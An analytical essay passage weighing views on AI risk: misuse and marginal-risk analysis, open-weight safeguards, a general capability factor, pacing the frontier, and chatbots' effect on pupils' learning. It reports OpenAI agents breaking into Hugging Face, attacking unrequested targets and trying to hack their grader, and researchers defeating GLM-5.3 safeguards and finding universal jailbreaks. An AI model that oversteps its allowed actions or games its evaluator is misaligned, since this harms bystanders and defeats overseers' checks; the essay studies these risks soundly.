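A developer could instead give the model more information, for example by letting it read the user's search history before helping or refusing. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks least privilege, a basic rule of computer security that a program should get only the access it needs for its task. It would also give thieves another way to steal people's private data.

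American law once moved from judging content to judging use, much as *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) recommends for AI. The paper describes how, after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions.

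### The exceptions

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some output is bad whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children or copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

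This correction is important, though it appears only in a footnote. The two cases differ in how much honest use a blanket refusal would block. Missing context can't explain the difference, because the model lacks the decisive fact in both. Refusal could easily be the better choice for some dangerous science, since few people need a chatbot's help to make a virus more harmful, and a developer could vet the ones who do.

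Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. Such research can contribute to vaccines as well as to more dangerous pathogens. The company could decide that helping was too risky without establishing which of these the person wanted.

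*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), an early reply to the 2024 essay, reached a similar conclusion. It agrees with many of the essay's points but argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said they do not oppose training models to refuse, which can deter casual wrongdoers. The disagreement is now mostly about how much to rely on that training.

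### Working out what a model adds

If a model can always be misused, the useful question is how much worse it makes things. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for answering this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps, shown here with the bookshop and some invented numbers:

1. *Threat.* Specify who would do what, and to whom. Marketing firms post fake reviews of their clients' novels on a bookshop's website.
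2. *Existing risk.* Find out how much of this happens already. The firms pay people to write 10,000 fake reviews a month.
3. *Existing defences.* Find out how much of it gets through. The shop's filter removes 90%, so 1,000 appear.
4. *Added risk.* Estimate what changes when the model arrives. The firms now send 30,000 a month, the filter still removes 90%, and 3,000 appear. The model has added 2,000.
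5. *Ease of defence.* Ask how readily defenders could respond. The shop starts to require proof of purchase and removes 97%, so 900 appear, which is fewer than before the model existed.
6. *Uncertainty.* State the assumptions that could change the answer. The shakiest one here is that the filter catches AI-written reviews as often as human ones. If it caught only 70% of them, 9,000 would appear at the fourth step.

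Someone who raises the alarm after a test shows that the model writes convincing fake reviews has covered little of this list. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about an early OpenAI study of biological threats. They consider its comparison of people using a model with people using the internet a real improvement on earlier work, but the study measured only a few hours of looking things up. An attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and equipment, and the study didn't test whether a model could help with those.

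The method produced different results for different misuses. In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, openly released models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from sexual images made without consent. A single judgement on whether open models are safe would have hidden that difference.

The finding about software flaws is no longer a good general guide, because it described the models of early 2024 and models have since become able to turn flaws into working attacks. The method remains useful, since anyone can apply it again to newer models. But a lawmaker who took "low marginal risk" as a lasting fact about open models would have been wrong within about two years.

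Narayanan and Kapoor compare a new model with existing models as well as with older tools, so their approach could miss a long series of small additions to risk. OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of 2021 is better suited to catching them.

Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to keep testing for dangerous abilities so that the results can serve as an early warning. If tests show that AI can now automate a complete attack, for example, people who run email systems and networks can prepare. They would prefer that outsiders run the tests, because a company has a good reason not to find out what its own model can do. If it built the best possible hacking system out of that model, it might have to admit that it was releasing something it couldn't make safe.

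### Catastrophe without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can say how probable an AI catastrophe is. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, like the one insurers have for car accidents, or an exact model of the process, like the one a poker player has. Forecasters have neither for AI catastrophe, so they rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a numerical risk threshold of the kind Koessler and colleagues prefer would have very little basis.

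Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe caused by a model acting against people's intentions a "speculative" risk because they think research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved whether it would. But research might also show that the risk from a runaway AI is real, so the comparison is a better argument for doing the research than for relaxing in the meantime.

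A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal reaches a similar position. Its two authors claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. They accept that governments, criminals and others could do terrible damage with AI tools, even if the software is neither autonomous nor self-aware. But they reject talk of "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or cause something comparably bad.

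The best example in the Breakthrough piece is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which tried to rule out ways AI could cause human extinction. According to the piece, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though there are enough to kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. But RAND considered it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by secretly manufacturing huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The Breakthrough piece questions why an AI that could commandeer that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. It concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, which is surely correct if that standard would treat a war that killed a billion people as acceptable.

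Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, is blunter. He told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to the leading AI companies because they help recruit certain kinds of people. Even if companies repeat these warnings for that reason, the warnings could still be correct.

The same article has better evidence for the view that surroundings matter. RAND concluded that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards, but that this could change if armed forces built AI models into their decision-making. On that account, the same model could be harmless or catastrophic depending on what people connect it to.

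Doubts about extinction only slightly weaken the case for capability thresholds, though. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, and people can want to prevent that without believing that humanity could end.

### When anyone can download the model

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that keeping a model on its own servers gives a company one advantage, the ability to watch how people use it. Identifying a wrongdoer afterwards is much easier than making the model refuse at the right moment, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes at the attack itself. The company loses that advantage with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter.

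SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, says GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by only a few months on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

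Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A criminal may well get more out of a slightly weaker model that always helps than out of the world's best model if it keeps refusing.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, and found it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. CAISI's full assessment adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist trick prompts. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that broadly defeat a model's refusals, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which run on company servers. Their makers can fix those models, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have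 copied.

Both sides can cite the SaferAI result. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor because ranking the models by ability would have put them in the wrong order of danger. But much of the difference came from developers' decisions about the models, such as training Claude to refuse and keeping its files private. They made those decisions long before anyone used the models in a particular setting.

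Z.ai itself came to treat ability as a reason for caution with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it announced that it would hold back the model's files for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The extra work doesn't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They published through Anthropic, which sells competing models and so has an interest in the result, though they also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

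### Whether defenders have enough time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new technology. In this sense they call AI "normal", like electricity and the internet. Their May 2026 essay accepts that criminals can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, and bases their argument about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability.

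Proponents of this view cite earlier tools as evidence. Fuzzers, programs that feed software vast numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders still benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Proponents acknowledge that not every such change was painless. When self-spreading programs first appeared on the internet, attackers had a complete advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

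They also think that withholding powerful models from most people delays wide access by a few months at most, and recent measurements are roughly consistent with this. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put recent open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Fasano and colleagues put the gap at about five months for the skills that kept Claude Mythos Preview from public release. In the meantime, defenders with access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

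A delay of a few months between a dangerous closed model and an equivalent open one can be useful, at least to organisations that move quickly. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable software and starts on the day the closed model appears. If the open model follows eight months later, the hospital is exposed for four months. If it follows after five months, the hospital is exposed for seven. A software company that can fix everything in six weeks is safe in both cases.

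The Next Web reports an argument over this between Papadatos and Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and Delangue says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos considers that overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's example is a company full of AI engineers, so it is weak evidence about hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk.

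They propose what they call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools and hospitals, and offer rewards for reporting flaws in their systems. In biology, they could require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI models. A ban on releasing powerful models could fail all at once if somebody found a much cheaper way to train them, and enforcing it might require licences for models and limits on what researchers can publish.

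That is a good argument against relying on restriction for years, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that limiting access might help in the short run, and they admit that the American government has done little to build resilience and isn't known for doing this kind of work well. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience the most neglected part of the response. If safety depends on a model's surroundings, a powerful model released into badly defended surroundings is dangerous now, even if better defences would one day make it safe.

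Biology is the hardest case for this view. Defenders learned from early computer worms by failing to stop them, but they can't learn that way from an engineered epidemic, so screening has to be in place before the ability to create one spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the physical work of making a weapon gives defenders several points at which to stop it, which is true as long as that work remains difficult.

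This view assumes that new abilities arrive gradually enough for people to see them coming. Narayanan (2026) states this condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that the normal-technology framework is the right way to think about AI's effects unless the pattern breaks, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

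## The view that rising general ability is itself the warning

Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into software to its general skill with code. Some people find that explanation more alarming than the hacking itself. If dangerous abilities emerge as by-products of useful ones, a list of dangerous abilities will always lag behind the models, so it is more important to watch how capable they are becoming overall. A chatbot that writes a better book report than last year's would then be a small warning because, although the report is harmless, whatever improved it has probably improved other abilities too.

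In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about the dangers of AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward zingers more than truth, and he repeated that most of the doomsday scenarios are preposterous. Alexander replied with his own open letter.

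### A quantity or a mechanism

In the passage of his letter that Alexander quotes, Pinker accuses the pessimists of treating intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that however well it reasons, it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, a machine's becoming very good at essays is not by itself a reason to expect it to design a pathogen next.

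Alexander replies that the argument for worry needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human beings. He cites a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. The paper argued that size has no single meaning, since a snake is long but thin and a bubble has a lot of surface but hardly any substance.

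Alexander also has evidence that different abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a number called *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He says the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in either. He adds that the same models are better at carrying out long projects and at understanding their own situation. Those last two abilities matter most for safety because they would make a misbehaving model harder to stop.

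### What 80% of the variance means

For this claim about AI, Alexander relies on Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 openly available models on eight standard tests covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages.

They then applied principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted average of the columns that spreads the models out most, the second captures as much of the remaining spread as possible, and so on. In this table the first component accounted for nearly 80% of all the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first drew on all eight tests, the second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third was mostly programming.

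Alexander overstates this by saying that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores on *any* benchmark. The 80% is for the whole table of scores, so the factor could explain nearly all the variance on one test and much less on another. The figure also doesn't cover tests that Ruan and colleagues left out, such as tests of essay writing or hacking.

The number also sounds tighter than it is. Suppose there were only two tests, essays and hacking, with scores on a common scale and a correlation of *r* between them. The first component's share of the variance would be

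(1 + *r*) / 2

so a share of 80% needs a correlation of only 0.6. The share of the variation in one test that the other accounts for is *r*², which here is 36%. With eight tests that all correlate equally, the formula becomes (1 + 7*r*) / 8, and a share of 80% needs a correlation of about 0.77. One test would then account for about 60% of the variation in another. Someone who used a model's essay score to guess its hacking score would typically be off by about a third less than someone who guessed the average every time. That's worth having, but nobody should release a model on the strength of it.

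Two further findings support Alexander's view. Within each family of models trained the same way, the general score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same broad improvement. Ruan and colleagues could also predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5 and simple tests that involved no tools. So ordinary test scores can help predict what a later model will be able to do as an agent.

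That prediction relied heavily on programming scores, though, so a chatbot's ability to write programs is a better early sign of hacking ability than its ability to write essays.

### Shoe sizes and reading scores

Among children aged five to sixteen, shoe size predicts reading ability well because both increase with age, but among fifteen-year-olds it is nearly useless. A table of AI models' test scores could easily have the same problem. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on any two tests will tend to correlate even if the skills they measure are unrelated.

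David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute checked for this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). He took 19 models with complete scores on five tests and found that the first component explained 90% of the variance. When he subtracted from each score the amount that the model's release date alone would predict, the share fell to 77%. A model that is good for its age on one test therefore tends to be good for its age on the others, and release date explains only part of the pattern.

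The pattern may be weakening. On a set of four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish anything. Two of the tests in his data, writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions, hardly correlated (0.04). That sample was also small, but the result counts against inferring hacking ability from book reports, since a book report draws mainly on knowledge and hacking mainly on code.

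Krakauer also reports that after he subtracts the general factor, most pairs of tests correlate negatively, by −0.24 on average. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the factor had been hiding. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because subtracting something close to a plain average from five scores leaves five remainders that add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one test therefore has to be below it on another. With five tests of equal spread, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that remain positively correlated, such as advanced mathematics with advanced science, may still reflect specialised abilities.

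*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests, and presented this partly as a criticism of the tests, many of which measure the same thing. Krakauer cites an earlier study of 591 models in which one factor explained 66%. An analysis described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) split models' results into several related abilities, and the largest, comprehension, explained only 33% of the variance that the tests shared. Studies find a general factor fairly reliably, but its size depends on which models and tests are included and on whether the analyst looks for one factor or several.

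None of these studies can show what the factor is. It might be a real general capacity inside the models, or it might only reflect that nearly all of them have a similar design, learn from much the same text and come from companies that compete on the same tests. For Alexander's purposes, the difference doesn't matter much while the companies keep going as they are, because all the abilities would keep rising either way. It matters more for an ability that nobody trains or tests for, which would rise with the rest if the factor is a general capacity but might not if the factor comes from training for the same tests.

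Book reports have also become too easy to be good evidence. Krakauer notes that once the leading models all score near the top of a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. A good essay on *Frankenstein* would have been informative in 2019, when few models could have written one. Now a cheap chatbot and a model that can break into a well-defended browser may both get an A. A bad essay would be more informative, provided somebody had tried hard to get a good one.

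### How the old predictions did

Alexander's letter gives an unflattering account of Pinker's record on AI. According to Alexander, Pinker doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent, and doubted it again in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus had pointed out that models of the day couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added one. Alexander expected larger models to solve this and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023, Pinker observed that models failed to infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander writes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

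Pinker has conceded some of this. According to *哈佛大学心理学家*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he admits in his letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected companies to release them so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents seriously, and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and human control. In practice, his position is close to that of many of the people he is arguing with.

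The bad predictions don't refute his view of intelligence, because a mechanism that is good at some things and bad at others can still get better at both. But his view has been a poor guide to where the improvement would stop. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually. He says only that nobody has given a good reason to expect this at any particular level, such as just below human ability, and on the record so far he is right.

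The pessimists' record is harder to judge. Alexander's expectation that larger models would fix the failures of smaller ones held up well. He also helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast with two endings, in one of which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) points out that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year when they published, and that it was about six weeks away when he wrote. This criticism is a little unfair, because the scenario places the killing in mid-2030 and the forecasters' median estimates were already later than 2027 at publication.

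So that forecast has neither failed nor succeeded yet. Alexander's good record of predicting what models can do is evidence about how fast they improve, but very little evidence about what a much better model would do to people. That record therefore doesn't make his estimates of the chance of extinction reliable, which Pinker gives as between one in five and one in three.

### What comes after today's models

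Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, see today's chatbots mainly as a sign of what is coming. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which is critical of the pair, describes their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a summary of their fears about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky compares humanity to ants on a building site, where the builders have nothing against the ants but want a skyscraper where the ant heap is.

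If this view is right, clean test results for the current model offer little reassurance, because the concern is about a later model. This also makes the view hard to check. With capability thresholds, a developer at least knows what to measure, but someone who fears the successor can accept every measurement of the present model and remain just as afraid. Its proponents usually answer that by the time a test could settle the matter, it would be too late to act on the result. That may be true, but their case still depends on extrapolation.

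Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, extrapolates much less far. In September, he called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, for two reasons (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly, he wrote, because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

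Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models provide a wealth of evidence about what can go wrong, and that another year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

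This argument is more careful than simply inferring danger from improvement. It requires a period when models are strong enough to learn from but still weak enough to contain, and the case for waiting until 2026 depends on that period being reasonably long. If progress is speeding up, as Amodei says, the period is getting shorter, and some of the preparation he wants would have been better done before it began.

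His second reason isn't really about general ability either. The swarm was alarming because of what it tended to do, which test scores don't measure. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei argued that a model's danger depends heavily on how its makers train it, test it and guard against misuse. If so, two models with the same general score could pose quite different risks, and the score is a warning only to the extent that safety work falls behind it.

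Amodei runs a company that sells these models, but the essay is hard to dismiss as a trick against competitors when competitors agreed with it. Business Standard reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Agreeing is easy, though, until one of them has to hold back a model while the others don't.

### Fences for dinosaurs

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport thinks the extrapolation skips a step. His *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* responds to an interview Yudkowsky gave about the book. Newport complains that Yudkowsky discusses controlling superintelligence without first explaining why he expects anyone to build it. He compares this to spending an hour at a bioethics conference on the best fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*, when the audience would first want to know why the speaker expected anyone to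 clone one.

Newport says that when he presses people on this, nearly all of them answer that someone will build an AI slightly smarter than us, which will build a smarter one, and so on. He calls this a sleight of hand because it leaves the hard part to a machine that doesn't exist. As evidence that such a machine was a long way off, he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations.

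That evidence went out of date within about a year, when GPT-6 Astra was finding unknown flaws in the engine of the Chrome browser. The objection itself has held up better. Models write excellent code and speed up research, so people do less of the work, but people are still involved, and the models have not shown that they can run the whole process alone. Business Standard reports OpenAI's position that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening, although its agents can complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. METR also had doubts about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

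A reader who works on the safety of superintelligence and shares Newport's doubts about language models made a good point in a reply to the post. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, and the sceptics among them thought it might take 15 years instead of five, a talk about fences would be sensible. The reader also pointed out that if language models turn out to be a dead end, researchers will look for something else. Newport mainly disputes a particular route and a short timetable, and a risk can deserve attention even if he is right about both.

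By September 2026 Newport was more worried about the present. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI, which he says took a common technology, removed its restrictions and ran it with poor containment. He expects more "cyber mayhem" but not extinction. His view is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, since he locates the danger in what a company did with its agents. But GPT-2 could not have caused that accident, however reckless OpenAI had been.

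### Dangerous models that can't write an essay

A model can be dangerous without general ability, so rising general ability shouldn't be the only warning sign. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological abilities, and that the first society-wide harms may well come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

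The virus experiment that Musheno describes for CSIS shows how little general ability such a model needs. The researchers' models, trained on genetic sequences, could not review a novel, yet they designed viruses that worked. Those viruses infect bacteria and are no danger to people. But someone who judged models by their essays, or by any of the tests in Ruan and colleagues' table, would miss a model like this.

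The same experiment gives some support to Pinker's point that some knowledge comes only from observation. Roughly 19 in every 20 of the genomes the researchers synthesized failed, and they could find out which only by making them. The need for observation is a serious obstacle in biology, but a much smaller one in hacking, where trying things out is quick and cheap, and it hardly applies in mathematics. It therefore slows models down by very different amounts in different fields, which is a reason to expect them to become dangerous in some fields well before others.

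The general models are also uneven. Alexander grants that current AI is "spiky", better than people at many things and worse at others, and expects it to surpass people at the rest eventually. Even if it does, the order in which it gains abilities will matter. A model that learns to attack hospitals' computers two years before it learns to repair them poses a different problem from one that learns both together, though both could have the same average score.

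### What a correlation leaves out

Imagine that 20 models take an essay test and a hacking test, and that the scores correlate at 0.9. The best of them can break into well-defended systems. Now imagine another 20 with the same essay scores but hacking scores exactly 40 points lower, so that none of them can break into anything. The correlation is still 0.9, and the general factor explains just as much of the variance. A correlation measures whether two scores rise and fall together, not how high either one is, and a capability threshold depends only on how high a score is.

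Finding the threshold requires testing at least a few models directly for the dangerous ability. General scores then become useful for predicting what later models can do. If one model failed the hacking test badly and a somewhat better one nearly passed, a developer has good reason to expect the next to pass, and can tighten security before training finishes. A sharp rise in general ability is also a reason to look for dangerous skills that aren't on anyone's list. But a high general score can't show that a model has crossed a particular line, and a specialised biological model could be dangerous despite a low one. A developer could sensibly use general scores to decide when to run the expensive direct tests, but not as a substitute for them.

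## The view that everyday use already deserves serious concern

The arguments so far assume that an AI writing book reports is harmless and that the danger lies elsewhere. Some people think this gets the priorities wrong, because pupils are already having chatbots do their homework, while an epidemic made with a chatbot's help is still only a possibility.

The case for this view depends on scale. If each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 lost the equivalent of $300 a year in skills they never learned, the total would be $210 billion a year. The $300 figure is invented, but it illustrates how a harm too small for a teacher to notice in one pupil could reach the "hundreds of billions of dollars" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Also, many of the people affected are children, who have difficulty judging what they are giving up.

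Whether the harm is real is a separate matter, and the best evidence on it comes from schools.

### What pupils can do once the chatbot is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils. According to PsyPost, it took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes and four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version, which KQED says gave hints without revealing the answer. A third group practised without AI. Everyone then took an exam unaided.

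| Practised with | Practice results, compared with no AI | Later unaided exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

A pupil who would have scored 60 in the exam after practising alone would have scored about 50 after practising with the ordinary chatbot. The researchers assigned the tools at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from weaker pupils choosing to use AI. Bastani and colleagues think pupils relied too heavily on the chatbot while practising.

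The tutoring version avoided most of the damage. But its users did more than twice as well in practice as pupils who had worked alone, and then no better in the exam, so the practice marks were a useless guide to what they had learned. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can stop pupils from learning something, but weak evidence about its lasting effect on their skills. The exam covered material the pupils had just practised, and those who didn't learn it then could still learn it later.

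Chatbots can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from a human tutor or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, although the ChatGPT and human tutor groups did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers decided what help people saw in that study, whereas the Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot could ask it for the answer.

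### Essays and brain waves

The experiment most similar to writing a book report also provides the weakest evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over three sessions with a chatbot, a search engine or no tools. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through scalp sensors and used it to estimate how strongly different brain areas were working together. These connections were weakest in the chatbot group and strongest in the group with no tools. Chatbot users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them accurately.

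People would be expected to show less brain activity when an AI does most of a task, just as a passenger's brain is presumably less busy than a driver's. The lower activity doesn't show that using AI damages the brain. Difficulty quoting from the report is more worrying for a teacher, since a pupil who can't recall a report probably didn't think much about the book.

Only the fourth session could test for lasting effects. The chatbot users wrote without help, and some of their connectivity measures stayed low. But only 18 people took part, split between those giving up the chatbot and those trying it for the first time. Those giving it up had also missed three rounds of writing unaided, so they may only have been out of practice. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, think the results could support a more conservative reading. Scientific American's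 *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports similar warnings from other scientists. These critics are right, because the study justifies running a larger one but falls far short of showing that chatbots rot the brain.

### Ten years of maths problems

The larger study, published in May 2026, looked at maths instead of essays. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, from 2015 to 2025. They had no record of who used a chatbot, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move things around on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot.

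Time spent on graph problems stayed steady after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while time on word problems fell. The researchers fitted a constant rate of change, β, to the logarithm of the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems. After 11 quarters the total change is

exp(11β) − 1

High-school students spent 31.3% less time, college students 26.9% less and middle-school pupils 9.0% less. Grade 5 pupils, who are about ten, showed no detectable change. This age pattern makes sense if AI is the cause, because older students do more of their work alone.

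Students might have finished faster just because they had become more efficient. To check, Rismanchian and colleagues used a placement test that more than 400 American colleges give to new students, some of whom take it under supervision and others at home. Students at home answered word problems 11.6% faster relative to graph problems, but this difference disappeared under supervision.

They then checked whether students still knew the material, using randomly assigned questions. The odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% at home. If 70% of supervised students used to get a question right, a 25% fall in the odds means that about 64% do now. The size of the loss is very uncertain, since the study's margin of error runs from 57% to almost no change. But the rise at home makes AI a more convincing explanation, because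 a worse curriculum is unlikely to have improved scores there.

The practice records and the test results come from different groups of students, so nobody can show that a particular student skipped the work and later failed the question. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Even so, the study is the best evidence that the Turkish result wasn't peculiar to one school. It covers nearly three years of ordinary use, but it follows successive groups of students, so it can't show whether the weaker ones catch up.

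Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, in which 20% relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of the students who showed clear signs of using AI denied it. Their denials are a reason to doubt self-reported surveys, including the one in which McClain and colleagues found that only one in ten pupils do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot.

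### Advice and company

Young people also take their worries to the chatbot that does their homework. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a study by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It reports that 68% had asked AI for advice, and that the 33% who had used it as a companion were lonelier than those who had not.

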